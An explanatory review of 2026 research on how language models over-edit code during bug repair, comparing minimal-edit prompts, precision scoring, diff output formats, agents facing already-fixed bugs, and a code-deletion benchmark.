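Maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, judge patches on more than whether they pass the tests. In a 2026 review cited by Ebrahimi and colleagues, maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects judged 296 agent-written patches, most of which had passed the tests. Their acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below the benchmark score. They also rejected about a third of the human-written patches they reviewed, all of which the projects had originally accepted, and the 24-point gap already accounts for this strictness.

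The maintainers objected to verbose code and departures from project conventions, but also to patches that did not fix the issue or broke something else. The review did not count how many rejected patches kept code that the developer had removed. It therefore supports the point that passing tests is not enough, but it does not show that retained code was the reason for the rejections. The agents also had only one attempt and received no feedback, whereas human developers can usually revise a patch after review. Some of the rejected patches might have been acceptable if the prompt had stated what the maintainers wanted.

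## Asking for minimal changes in single-function bug repair

Nobody had told the models behind those submitted patches to keep their changes small. To test the effect of that instruction, Zhu and colleagues gave current models 400 faulty Python functions under two prompts that differed in a single clause, then compared the size and correctness of the repairs.

### The tasks and the two prompts

The functions come from BigCodeBench, a public set of Python problems with reference solutions and tests. They are short, with a median of 10 executable lines and a maximum of 34. The researchers put one fault into 232 of them and two faults into the other 168. The most common type (23% of faults) adds, changes or removes a check for an unusual input. Others swap an arithmetic operator (18%) or a comparison operator (13%), alter a constant (11%), or shift the end of a range by one (11%). Every reference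 fix changes at most two lines, and 92% change at most two tokens.

Each model received the problem statement, the faulty function, and an instruction to leave the function's signature, default arguments and docstring alone. The generic prompt ended with "Fix and complete my function." The other prompt differed only in continuing that sentence with "but keep as much of the original code as possible".

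The generic request is to "complete" a function that the user has "written so far", which could suggest that code is missing. Both prompts contain these words, so they don't bias the comparison, but they may have encouraged additions under both. A plain "fix the bug" request might produce smaller edits by default.

The researchers ran 50 model settings, 24 with reasoning (the model works through intermediate steps before it answers) and 26 without. The settings are not independent tests, because many models appear in both groups and several are successive versions of the same model. In the main comparison, each setting produced one answer per task and prompt.

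### Results across 50 model settings

With the added clause, average excess edit distance fell by about a third, from 0.195 to 0.131. For a function of 110 tokens, that is roughly 14 needless token changes instead of 21. Added cognitive complexity fell by 26.6%. Pass@1 rose from 81.49% to 83.74%, or about nine more tasks out of 400. The 95% confidence interval for the increase was 1.5 to 3.1 percentage points.

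Excess edit distance fell in every setting. Pass@1 rose in 40 settings, fell in nine and stayed the same in one. Individual models responded very differently:

| Model setting | Excess, generic | Excess, with clause | Pass@1, generic | Pass@1, with clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 High | 0.299 | 0.159 | 82.3% | 83.3% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning | 0.395 | 0.226 | 72.3% | 81.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, no reasoning | 0.070 | 0.056 | 91.8% | 93.2% |
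| Qwen3 235B 2507, no reasoning | 0.304 | 0.296 | 71.5% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.232 | 0.171 | 82.0% | 78.2% |
| Magistral Medium | 0.224 | 0.207 | 76.8% | 72.8% |
| Average of all 50 | 0.195 | 0.131 | 81.5% | 83.7% |

The clause cut excess changes nearly in half for GPT-5.5 High, OpenAI's model at its highest reasoning effort. The model still changed more than twice as much unneeded code as Anthropic's Opus 4.7 did without the clause. About three quarters of the settings had more excess with the clause than Opus 4.7 had without it. For a developer who wants small repairs, the choice of model can therefore matter more than the clause.

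A newer model does not necessarily make fewer unnecessary changes. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had an excess of 0.060 by default and 0.033 with the clause, both lower than Opus 4.7's. Models can also differ widely on a single task. For the function with one wrong boundary, where GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, the researchers gave 20 frontier models the same input five times each. Among the models whose five repairs all passed, the median number of inserted lines ranged from 2 to 60.

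DeepSeek R1 and Mistral's Magistral Medium had the largest drops in correctness, each losing about 15 of 400 tasks. R1's repairs also became about a quarter smaller, so small edits may have been harder for it to get right. Magistral's repairs barely shrank, which makes that explanation less likely. Either drop could be due to chance. The margin of error for one setting is about 5.5 points if the two runs are treated as independent samples, though it is probably narrower because both runs use the same tasks.

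In seven of the 50 settings, including Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 without reasoning, edit distance fell but added cognitive complexity rose. A model can comply with a request for minimal changes by keeping every old line and inserting a branch.

The lower average excess is unlikely to be due to a change in the set of repairs that passed. In many settings, models would have had to start failing tasks on which they made large edits and start passing about as many on which they made small ones.

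### Repeated samples and stricter wordings

Results from one answer per task could be partly due to chance, so the researchers also drew eight answers per task and prompt on a random 100 tasks for three models, including DeepSeek Chat V3.1. The clause still reduced excess edit distance, by 17% to 31% depending on the model, and raised Pass@1 by 3.3 to 3.6 points.

The wording matters more. On Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), the researchers compared the original clause with other instructions:

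| Instruction | Pass@1 | Excess edit distance | Added cognitive complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic request | 79.0% | 0.123 | 0.317 |
| Keep as much of the original code as possible | 80.3% | 0.074 | 0.249 |
| Make the smallest possible patch | 80.8% | 0.035 | 0.130 |
| Change at most three lines | 79.3% | 0.024 | 0.060 |
| Localize the bug, then fix it | 81.3% | 0.050 | 0.086 |

The three-line budget gave the smallest edits, with about 80% less excess editing than the generic request. Its Pass@1 was slightly higher than the generic request's and slightly lower than the other instructions'. Qwen3-14B solved only eight more tasks with the best instruction than with the worst, too few to say that any of the instructions makes it more or less accurate.

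When told to keep as much code as possible, Qwen3-14B still had an excess of 0.074. With a line budget, its excess fell to a third of that and it passed about as many tests, so the model could avoid most of the excess that remained under the milder instruction.

A three-line budget is safe here because every reference fix fits within it, but a developer with an unfamiliar bug doesn't know how many lines the fix needs. "Make the smallest possible patch" doesn't require that number and came close to the same result, so it is the more practical instruction. The researchers did not try the stricter wordings on GPT-5.5 or the other frontier models, so we don't know how much of those models' remaining excess editing a firmer request would remove.

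### What the unneeded edits contain

Suppose a function should return the average of every run of `width` neighboring values, but its loop stops one step early:

```python
def window_means(values, width):
    means = []
    for i in range(len(values) - width):
        means.append(sum(values[i:i + width]) / width)
    return means
```

The smallest fix adds `+ 1` inside the call to `range`. A model that over-edits might return this instead:

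```python
def window_means(values, width):
    if values is None or len(values) == 0:
        return []
    if width <= 0 or width > len(values):
        raise ValueError("width is out of range")
    values = [float(v) for v in values]
    total = sum(values[:width])
    means = [total / width]
    for i in range(width, len(values)):
        total += values[i] - values[i - width]
        means.append(total / width)
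    return means
```

Both versions would pass tests that use an ordinary list and a sensible width. But the rewrite adds ten lines and removes three, while the fix replaces one. The rewrite also raises an error when given three values and a width of five, while the corrected original returns an empty list. A program that relies on the empty list would crash.

Zhu and colleagues examined such edits on a larger set of 2,000 faulty functions, with five variants of each of the 400 tasks. Five frontier models produced 10,000 repairs, of which 8,195 passed. The researchers had GPT-5.5 label the changes in the 530 passing repairs with an excess of at least 0.5. A repair could receive several labels.

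| Type of unneeded edit | Share of the 530 repairs |
|---|---|
| Broad checks, validation or fallbacks | 64.2% |
| A new way of computing the result | 63.2% |
| Changed outputs or side effects | 34.7% |
| Extra features, such as more detailed plots | 23.6% |
| Backup resources or hardcoded data | 3.2% |

The invented example above would receive the top three labels. In a real example, GPT-5.5 repaired a function that should have written measurements of processor use to a file, one record per line. Its version collected all the measurements and wrote them as a single JSON array. The repair passed the tests, but a program reading the file line by line would no longer get separate records. In another case, DeepSeek V3.2 had to correct a constant and an index in a plotting function, but it also built a new figure with scatter points, an analytic curve, a legend and a grid.

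GPT-5.5 designed the categories and applied them, and about 40% of the labeled repairs were its own. Without those repairs, the share with added checks falls to 53.0% and the share with a new computation rises to 69.7%, so both remain common. Five different models labeled a separate sample consistently, except for changes to outputs and side effects, where they agreed only moderately.

These 530 repairs are extreme cases, making up 6.5% of the repairs that passed. About half of the passing repairs had an excess of 0.1 or less, and nearly a third changed no more than the reference fix. A model with an average excess of 0.2 therefore more often makes a nearly minimal repair and occasionally replaces a large part of the code, rather than rewriting a fifth of every function.

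Over-editing also varied by fault type. It was greatest for slices that began or ended one position off, with an average excess of 0.353, yet models repaired 87.4% of these faults, the highest pass rate among the fault types with the most over-editing. This suggests that models don't over-edit mainly because they can't solve the problem, since harder faults should then have produced larger edits. Zhu and colleagues suggest that models treat a small indexing fault as a sign of missing checks or unsafe code elsewhere, and so rewrite code that was fine.

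### Reasoning and model size

Reasoning could help a model work out exactly what is wrong before it edits. On tasks that a model solved both with and without reasoning, reasoning slightly reduced excess edits under the generic prompt for most of the models compared, but slightly increased them for Opus 4.7. The results for complexity were mixed. GPT-5.5 had almost the same excess with and without reasoning, but it added more complexity with reasoning, 1.02 points per repair against 0.79.

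The results for individual settings suggest that reasoning helps some models make smaller edits, but only when the clause asks for them. Under the generic prompt, GPT-5.4 had a larger excess with reasoning than without it (0.395 against 0.327), but under the clause it had a smaller one (0.226 against 0.285). The same reversal occurred with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Kimi K2.5, though some of the differences were small. Among the exceptions, DeepSeek V3.2 had a slightly larger excess with reasoning even under the clause. These figures cover all passing repairs, not just tasks that both versions solved.

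Larger models did not consistently make smaller edits either. The researchers tested Qwen2.5-Coder models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Larger models generally passed more tests, but under the generic prompt, average excess rose from 0.108 at 14 billion parameters to 0.127 at 32 billion. The clause reduced excess across the range of sizes.

Among all 50 settings, however, the seven with an excess above 0.30 under the generic prompt passed 71% to 77% of tasks, while the eight with an excess below 0.10 passed 84% to 92%. A model that lacks the ability to find the fault may rewrite more code and fail more often. A habit of making extra edits may also lower the pass rate by breaking code that worked. Both can be true, and comparing models can't separate the two effects.

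### How far the results support a habit

Zhu and colleagues conclude that over-editing is a "default editing behavior, not an unavoidable capability limit", and the evidence is strong for the tasks they tested. The clause gave the models no new skill, but repairs shrank in every setting and the average pass rate rose. The stricter wordings removed most of Qwen3-14B's excess editing relative to the reference fix, without a clear loss of correctness. In five open-weight models, including one from the main comparison, average excess also fell from 0.176 to 0.121, and Pass@1 rose from 78.8% to 82.8%.

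The rise in Pass@1 is harder to interpret. Some of it may occur because models that edit less have fewer opportunities to break working code. Some may also occur because the clause implies that most of the code is fine, which is true of every function in the benchmark. The researchers acknowledge, when discussing their training experiments, that a correct solution on this dataset is one with minimal edits.

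If fewer breakages were the main cause, the models that over-edited most should have gained most. The seven settings with the largest default edits did gain more, 4.7 points on average compared with 1.7 for the eight with the smallest, but they also had many more failures to recover. In both groups, the net gain was roughly a sixth of the original failures, so this comparison doesn't favor either explanation.

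The instruction to localize the bug before fixing it comes close to testing the hint alone because, as the researchers describe it, it implies that the bug has a particular location but sets no limit on the edit. It reduced Qwen3-14B's excess from 0.123 to 0.050, a larger reduction than the request to keep the original code produced. Framing the task as a local repair may therefore be enough to prevent much of the rewriting. The benchmark has no bugs that need large fixes, which could have served as a control.

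The hint weakens the case that the clause makes models better at fixing bugs in general. It casts much less doubt on their ability to make small repairs, because the clause doesn't reveal which token is wrong. A model still has to find the fault and correct it without changing the rest of the code.

The experiment can't establish whether this ability extends to ordinary software work. The models received a complete function of about ten lines and a description of what it should do. In a real project, they may have to search many files for the fault, and the smallest correct change may be much larger. If they fail to edit precisely there, the cause could be a limit that these short tasks don't test.

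The main measure also combines additions with removals and replacements, so its drop from 0.195 to 0.131 could mean that models inserted fewer checks, rewrote fewer existing lines, or both. Lower added complexity suggests they wrote fewer new branches, but the researchers don't report the average numbers of added and deleted lines separately. The tasks also don't test whether models remove substantial obsolete code, since no reference fix touches more than two lines.

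### Evidence from other repair and editing tasks

Results are less favorable for real mistakes than for injected ones. Stoica, Rebedea and Mihaescu (2026), in *Large Language Models for Programming*, collected about 3,000 submissions by seven users of Codeforces, a competitive programming site. They paired incorrect programs with the same user's later correct version, dropped pairs that shared less than 60% of their lines, and kept 567 pairs after further filtering. They then asked GPT-5 nano, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.1 to repair programs from this set by changing as few lines as possible, warning that "the more lines you change, the more points you lose".

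Even with this warning, the models tended to change more lines than the users had, and they sometimes produced an entirely new solution. The researchers divided the similarity between the faulty program and the model's repair by the similarity between the faulty program and the user's repair, so a ratio of 1 means that the model preserved as much as the user did. The wording of the request mattered here too. Where the user had changed very little, the researchers highlight a ratio of 0.83 for the basic repair prompt and 0.93 for a version improved by automatic prompt optimization. If a user replaced one line of a 40-line program, a ratio of 0.83 corresponds to the model replacing about five.

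The models also solved more problems when they wrote a program from scratch than when they patched the faulty one, even when the user's own fix was small. This suggests that they can struggle to work within someone else's code, which a habit of rewriting wouldn't explain. But Codeforces problems are common in training data, as Stoica and colleagues acknowledge, so a model writing from scratch may partly recall a known solution. Both repair prompts also asked for small changes, so the experiment doesn't show how much that instruction reduced the edits.

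Results on larger changes are even less encouraging. In *CROCODIL*, Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) had five models apply changes from real pull requests to Rust functions. Models had written the starting versions, based on developers' functions of 20 to 200 lines. In one case, Olmo3 7B, a small open-weight model, made the requested change but also renamed a variable from `tmp_dir` to `td`. A system prompt asking for the smallest possible edit did not consistently make edits smaller or more successful.

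That failure doesn't contradict the results on one-token bugs. A pull request can add a feature or change how a function works, so the model has to decide how much change is necessary, and asking for the smallest edit doesn't give it that information. The difference could also come from the models, since Olmo3 7B is far weaker than most of those in the 50 settings. However, strong models can also edit too much. In *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), frontier models explicitly told to make minimal repairs passed more than 76% of unit tests, but fewer than 45% of their edits were necessary.

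## Where minimal-edit instructions fall short or cost correctness

*Precise Debugging Benchmark* used a stricter prompt than the single clause Zhu and colleagues tested. It told models to fix only the bugs, make minimal edits, leave correct lines alone, and not write a new solution from the problem description. Even so, most of the lines edited by GPT-5.1-Codex and DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking did not count as necessary, although both were among the models that passed the tests most often.

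### Edit-level precision and bug-level recall

The researchers started with correct Python programs from BigCodeBench and from LiveCodeBench, a collection of competitive programming problems. They gave a language model a problem and its solution, and told it to introduce one realistic bug by adding, deleting or modifying a single line, so every bug has a known one-line fix. They kept a bug only if it made the program fail its tests. They then put up to four of these bugs into the same program, at least three lines apart, so that fixing one was unlikely to affect another.

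The scoring considers each bug separately. To check one bug, the researchers take the faulty program, apply the known fixes for all the other bugs, and add the model's edit for this one. If the program passes its tests, the model has fixed that bug. For a program with k bugs,

recall = (s₁ + … + sₖ) / k

precision = (s₁n₁ + … + sₖnₖ) / m

Here sᵢ is 1 if the model fixed bug i and 0 if it didn't, nᵢ is the number of lines in the known fix, and m is the number of lines the model edited in the whole program.

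Suppose a program has two one-line bugs. A model fixes the first, edits the second incorrectly, and rewrites six correct lines. Recall is 1/2 because it fixed one of the two bugs, and precision is 1/8 because only one of its eight edited lines fixed a bug. If it had fixed the second bug too, recall would be 1 and precision 2/8, and the program would pass its tests provided the six rewritten lines still worked.

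The published scores are slightly more lenient than this formula. For one-line bugs, a model can get credit for up to three lines per bug if its fix needs them, so replacing one faulty line with a correct three-line loop doesn't lower the score. Experienced Python programmers' ratings of how targeted the repairs were agreed reasonably well with precision (rank correlation 0.72).

### Results under the minimal-edit prompt

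| Model | Precision | Recall | Passed all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.8% | 81.4% | 75.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.4% | 83.5% | 78.1% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 65.8% | 77.2% | 70.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 51.7% | 75.6% | 74.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 45.0% | 71.2% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 39.7% | 71.7% | 76.1% |

The model with the highest pass rate here has the second-lowest precision. The scores are low partly because the researchers started with 7,591 programs and dropped 1,840 that at least seven of nine models had repaired perfectly. On all 7,591, precision is 50.3% for GPT-5.1-Codex and 56.0% for DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking.

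Recall is less reliable than precision for models that rewrite a lot. A program that passes all its tests should have no bugs left, so average recall should be at least as high as the pass rate. It is lower for the last two models in the table because the scoring can't always match a heavily restructured program to the original bugs. The researchers inspected passing repairs with imperfect recall and found that 70% were correct but too different from the reference to match.

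Newer models show the same split. On a set of harder bugs that span several lines, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each had a precision of 77.8%, compared with 60.9% for GPT-5.5. Opus 4.7 wrote the bugs in this set, which may have affected its score. Despite its lower precision, GPT-5.5 had almost the same recall as Opus 4.7 (83.0% against 83.4%) and passed the tests more often (84.3% against 75.8%), so its extra edits don't seem to result from being worse at finding the bugs.

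Among passing repairs that made every needed edit but also some unneeded ones (full recall but imperfect precision), 66.8% changed code that was already correct, such as by renaming variables or reordering statements. Redundant checks accounted for 9.8%, and complete rewrites for 7.8%.

Unneeded edits also reduce correctness. The researchers found that in 39.2% of failed repairs containing some correct edits, the model fixed every original bug but broke something else. In another 31.4%, the model made no unneeded edits but left at least one bug. An instruction to edit minimally could cause this second kind of failure by making a model stop too early, but the researchers don't report how often such failures occurred without the instruction.

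### Free prompts and repeated attempts

On a sample of 500 programs, the researchers also tried a free prompt, which asked for a corrected program without comments but set no limit on the edits. Precision fell substantially for every model they compared. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 40 percentage points, and GPT-5.1-Codex scored below 20%. Even Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-Coder scored below 60%. Recall also fell, though this may partly reflect rewrites that the scoring couldn't match rather than missed bugs.

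The researchers conclude that minimal-edit prompts are "necessary but insufficient" and don't fundamentally change how models behave. They attribute Gemini's high precision to following instructions rather than to any intrinsic awareness of its edits. The result is also consistent with imprecise editing being a default tendency, because if a few sentences in the prompt raise precision by 40 points, Gemini is already able to edit precisely.

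The evidence on GPT-5.1-Codex is less clear. The instruction seems to have at least doubled its precision, but about half or more of the lines it edited were still unnecessary. The model may have followed the instruction only loosely, or it may have had trouble fixing the bugs while reproducing everything else exactly. A firm line limit, like the one Zhu and colleagues tried, would help separate these explanations.

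Letting models revise failed repairs raised the pass rate and recall in both variants tested, but precision mostly stayed the same or fell. In the first variant, models could revise a repair up to three times and could see their earlier attempts. In the second, which the researchers call agentic, they also received the tests and error messages, and precision was often lower than without that feedback. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had the highest precision among the agentic systems, at only about 50%.

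The prompt's wording may have contributed to this result. Its description of the failed attempts included the words "AVOID THEM!", which could lead a model to try something quite different even if its last attempt was one line away from working. Only programs that the model had failed to repair got further attempts, so the extra edits were also made to harder programs.

### Compatibility with the one-clause effect

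All of this is consistent with the finding that one clause cuts excess editing by a third, because an instruction can make edits much smaller and still leave them far from minimal. If a model edits ten lines to fix a one-line bug, its precision is 10%. Cutting the nine unneeded lines by a third leaves six, which raises precision only to 1/7, or about 14%.

The two measures can also rate the same edit differently, because excess edit distance is relative to the size of the whole function, while precision is relative to the size of the edit. For example, a model might fix a one-token bug in a 240-token function and also rename a variable that appears once on each of nine other lines. Its excess edit distance is 9/240, or about 0.04, well below the average of 0.131 that Zhu and colleagues measured with the clause. But its precision is 10%, because nine of the ten edited lines didn't need to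 change.

Precision also depends on whether the repair works, so a low score can mean that a model edited too much, that its fixes failed, or both. A model that edits only the faulty line but gets it wrong has a precision of 0. Zhu and colleagues, by contrast, exclude failed repairs from their average.

Finally, the bugs are different. An early pilot for *Precise Debugging Benchmark* used mechanical bugs like many of those in the one-clause experiment, and frontier models reached at least 90% on both precision and pass rate. Partly for that reason, the benchmark uses harder bugs written by language models. The paper doesn't break down the pilot results by model, so they are only weak evidence, but they suggest that how closely a model can keep to a minimal fix depends a lot on the bug.

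The two benchmarks give largely similar results for individual models. In both, Opus 4.7 makes comparatively small repairs, while GPT-5.5 makes larger ones but still passes most of the tests.

### Diffs as a limit on edit size

The prompts in *Precise Debugging Benchmark* required models to output the whole corrected program, including the lines they didn't change. A coding tool can instead require a diff, in which the model writes only the parts that change. Code outside the diff stays as it was, so the format limits the edit without an instruction. But with a diff, a model may find the right fix and still fail, because the tool can't apply the diff or the diff puts the new code in the wrong place.

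Early evidence of this problem came from the open-source coding assistant Aider, which tested OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model now of historical interest. Aider's *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo less lazy* describes 89 tasks in which the model had to move a method out of its class. The model scored 20% when it wrote its edits as search-and-replace blocks and 61% when it wrote them as unified diffs, the format Git displays, partly because it less often wrote a placeholder comment instead of the code. The checks confirmed only that the method had moved and was about the right size, not that the program still worked.

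Aider's prompt encouraged GPT-4 Turbo to replace whole blocks of code, such as functions, instead of making small edits to single lines. Without this advice, editing errors rose by 30% to 50%, meaning that more diffs failed to apply or produced invalid code. Turning off Aider's methods for applying imperfect diffs had a much larger effect, increasing errors ninefold on an older set of exercises.

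Asking a model to output whole blocks rather than only the changed lines can still produce the same final edit. One of Aider's examples renames a variable that appears on three lines of a five-line function. A surgical diff replaces those three lines, and a block diff replaces all five. Both produce the same program, so a diff tool comparing it with the original would report three changed lines either way.

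Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *To Diff or Not to Diff?*, studied output formats more systematically. They trained the same small open-weight models on the same code edits, changing only the format in which the models had to write them. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, averaged over five sets of Python editing and repair tasks:

| Output format | Pass@1 |
|---|---|
| Whole program | 57.1% |
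| Diff located by line number, changed lines only | 14.1% |
| The same, with line numbers shown in the input | 31.1% |
| Diff located by matching text, as little context as possible | 45.7% |
| Diff located by matching text, at least three lines of context | 54.4% |
| Rewrites of whole blocks, such as loops | 56.0% |
| Rewrites of whole functions | 57.3% |

The most compact format reduced Pass@1 by 43 percentage points. Since the training edits were the same, most of this drop probably reflects difficulty in writing the diff, not in working out the fix. Showing line numbers in the input more than doubled the score, which suggests that many failures came from putting code in the wrong place. The patching tool accepted nearly all the numbered diffs, but an automatic code checker found serious damage in the resulting programs. Text-matching diffs failed more visibly, because the model often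 copied too little surrounding text to identify a unique location and the tool rejected the edit.

Cheng and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to code fragments, which are unnatural for models to write because their training data is mainly complete, well-formed code. The whole-function results support this explanation, since that format matched whole-program output without requiring the model to reproduce the entire file. But larger hunks also contain more text for the tool to match, so part of the improvement may come from placing edits more reliably.

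Larger models can also have trouble with an unfamiliar format. The researchers showed three larger models one example of the block format and asked them to use either that format or the whole program, whichever was shorter. DeepSeek V3.2 produced no valid change in 57.9% of cases, compared with 7.0% for GPT-5, often because DeepSeek fell back on standard diffs that the tool couldn't apply. Counting these invalid diffs as failed repairs would greatly understate DeepSeek's ability to fix the code.

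Cheng and colleagues measured correctness and output length, not how much of the program changed, so their results don't show whether diff formats reduce over-editing. They do suggest that developers should avoid making the model write the smallest possible diff. It is safer to ask for a small change, let the model rewrite the function that contains it, and compute the diff afterwards.

### Tasks that need no change

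Sometimes the smallest correct edit is no edit, because the bug report is out of date or someone has already fixed the problem. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) tested this case by applying the developer's fix to each of 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, then giving agents the original bug report. The agents could add tests, comments or documentation, but any change to the running code counted as a failure.

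Five recent models, working in several agent frameworks, changed the code in 35% to 65% of cases even though the latest commit had already fixed the reported problem. Some of these changes may have been harmless or even useful. In a review of Claude Sonnet 4.6's unsuccessful runs, 87.1% included a fix for a similar problem that nobody had reported, and 47.1% included an edit that did not change the program's behavior.

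The researchers compared four prompts on two of the models. The table gives the share of tasks in which the agent correctly left the code alone:

| Prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| The bug report alone | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the codebase to address the report | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it or, if it is gone, report that and change nothing | 80.5% | 88.5% |

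None of these is a minimal-edit instruction. A request to keep the change small still implies that a change is needed, so it might not work as well as the last prompt, which explicitly allows the agent to do nothing. That prompt did not noticeably reduce the models' success on ordinary, unfixed bugs. More reasoning made little difference. GPT-5.4 mini left the code alone in 61.5% of tasks at its lowest reasoning effort and 65.8% at its highest.

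Many of Sonnet 4.6's unneeded edits appear to have been a habit. With the last two prompts, it recognized that the bug was already fixed at almost the same rate, in 79.5% and 81.0% of runs. But it left the code alone in only 65.5% of tasks with one prompt, compared with 80.5% with the other, which presented doing nothing as an acceptable result. Without that option, it often edited the code even though it had the information it needed to leave it alone. The recognition rates are approximate because another language model labeled the runs, and its labels only partly matched those of human reviewers.

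*Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in repair tasks that agents couldn't complete without outside help. Nearly every run that needed help gathered enough evidence to show that it did, but 34.0% still used their entire budget. Giving the agents a tool for requesting help reduced that share to 6.7%.

Permission to do nothing has a cost, however. Gloaguen and colleagues also prepared 150 tasks in which the code contained an incorrect fix by a weaker model, GPT-5 nano, so the agent still had work to do. They tested the plain bug report and the prompt that allows no change. The shares below are again for leaving the code alone, which is now the wrong choice when the code is still broken:

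| Model and state of the code | Bug report alone | No change allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, already fixed | 65.0% | 80.5% |
| Sonnet 4.6, still broken | 70.7% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, already fixed | 60.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, still broken | 77.3% | 93.6% |

The agents left broken code alone more often than fixed code, even with the plain bug report, which suggests that they could not tell the two apart. The instruction made them less likely to edit either kind, but there is no sign that it made them better at judging whether an edit was needed. This poor judgment looks like a capability limit, unlike the habit of editing code they had already recognized as fixed.

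The incorrect fix also made the bugs much harder to solve. Given the plain bug report, Sonnet 4.6 resolved 8.7% of the 150 tasks when it started from the incorrect fix, compared with 27.3% when it started from the original code. The comparison with already fixed code is imperfect because the broken versions come only from tasks that GPT-5 nano got wrong, which are probably harder than average. But a developer who gives a model permission to do nothing can expect some real bugs to go unfixed, especially where an earlier patch makes the code look finished.

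## Asking explicitly for deletion

Ebrahimi and colleagues built a benchmark called CanItDelete to test whether models can remove large amounts of code, which can't be tested by asking for a small edit or none. Each of its 200 tasks is based on a real commit (a saved set of changes to a project) in which a developer deleted lines from a file and added none. The model receives the complete file and a short request to remove something. It doesn't have to find the right file or write replacement code.

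### Tasks chosen for difficulty

To build CanItDelete, the researchers searched the histories of the 100 most-starred active projects in each of Python and JavaScript, and found 79,074 deletion-only edits. They ranked these by file length, number of deleted lines and number of separate places those lines were in, weighted equally, and took the top 200, using at most one file per commit. The median task has a file of 1,551 lines, with 34 lines to delete in four separate places. Success rates on CanItDelete are therefore weak evidence of how often a model would get an easy deletion right, such as removing one unused function.

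GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the requests after seeing what the developer had deleted. The median request is eight words long. A language model, and then the researchers, checked that each request covered the whole deletion and that a reader could tell from the file alone where each part to delete starts and ends.

An invented example shows what can go wrong. Suppose the request is to remove CSV export from this file:

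```python
import csv
import json

def as_text(rows):
    return [[str(cell) for cell in row] for row in rows]

def export_csv(rows, out):
    csv.writer(out).writerows(as_text(rows))

def export_json(rows, out):
    json.dump(as_text(rows), out)

EXPORTERS = {
    "csv": export_csv,
    "json": export_json,
}
```

The correct edit removes four lines in three places: the `csv` import, the two-line `export_csv` function and its entry in `EXPORTERS`. The deletion is incomplete if the model leaves the import behind, or if it keeps `export_csv` and inserts a line that raises an error when someone calls it. The second edit resembles a Guard-and-Go patch because it adds new code where it should remove old code. If the model also removes `as_text`, it deletes too much and breaks JSON export.

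### Scoring by comparison with the developer's version

A program, not a language model, grades the outputs. It compares the original file with the developer's version to identify the lines that must be deleted. If the same line appears several times, the program records which copy the developer removed, and deleting a different copy doesn't count. An output passes if all the required code is gone and the remaining executable code matches the developer's version. Formatting and ordinary comments may differ, but comments that control tools such as type checkers may not change in ways that could affect behavior. Code that the model only disabled counts as still present.

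The program classifies a failure as an incomplete deletion if any of the code that had to be deleted remains. If all of that code is gone but the model also deleted or changed something else, the failure is an invalid edit. Most invalid edits are over-deletions.

This scoring catches leftover code that ordinary tests miss, and it gives the same result every time. However, it accepts only the developer's choice of what to delete. Suppose `export_json` did not use `as_text`. Removing CSV export would then leave that helper unused, and a careful programmer might delete it too. If the developer had kept it, the program would reject the tidier version as an over-deletion.

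### Results for twelve models

With the plain request, success ranged from 18.0% for Qwen3-30B to 79.0% for Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5.6 Sol came second with 74.0%, and the four strongest open-weight models scored between 65% and 67%. Nine of the tasks were solved by all twelve models, and 19 were solved by none. The projects are popular, so some models may have seen the developers' later versions in training, which would raise their scores.

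Incomplete deletions made up 69.8% of the failures. Ebrahimi and colleagues say the dominant kind of failure was adding code while keeping the target, but their breakdown by model doesn't clearly support this. If each model's percentages are weighted by its number of failures, adding code while keeping the target and removing only part of the target each account for about a quarter of the total, and over-deletion accounts for slightly more than either. For Opus 4.8, the most successful model, partial removal caused 40% of the failures and adding code while keeping the target caused only 12%.

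The researchers also observe that newer GPT models seem to replace one error with another. Between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, incomplete deletions fell from 114 tasks to 20, while invalid edits rose from 14 to 32. But an edit counts as invalid here only if the model removed all of the required code. GPT-4.1 did that in 86 tasks and made an invalid edit in 16% of them, compared with 180 tasks and 18% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer model is therefore much better at finishing a deletion and about as likely to damage something else when it does.

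### Four prompts with increasing help

To find out why models fail, Ebrahimi and colleagues gave five of them the same tasks under four prompts. Each prompt keeps the guidance from the one before it and adds something:

- The plain request contains only the short description of what to remove.
- The ban on workarounds requires complete removal and forbids guards, comments, disabled branches, fallbacks and replacement code.
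- The region pointers name the functions or other regions that contain the code, but not where the deletion begins and ends.
- The exact lines mark every passage to delete, with an instruction to preserve everything else.

The table shows the share of tasks each model completed successfully. Opus 4.8 had only 173 usable tasks because some responses from its provider failed, so its figure for the plain request differs slightly from the one above.

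| Model | Plain request | Ban on workarounds | Region pointers | Exact lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.6% | 79.8% | 82.7% | 97.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.0% | 72.0% | 74.0% | 80.5% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 67.0% | 67.0% | 68.5% | 85.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 66.5% | 64.0% | 73.5% | 87.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 25.0% | 27.5% | 27.0% | 56.5% |

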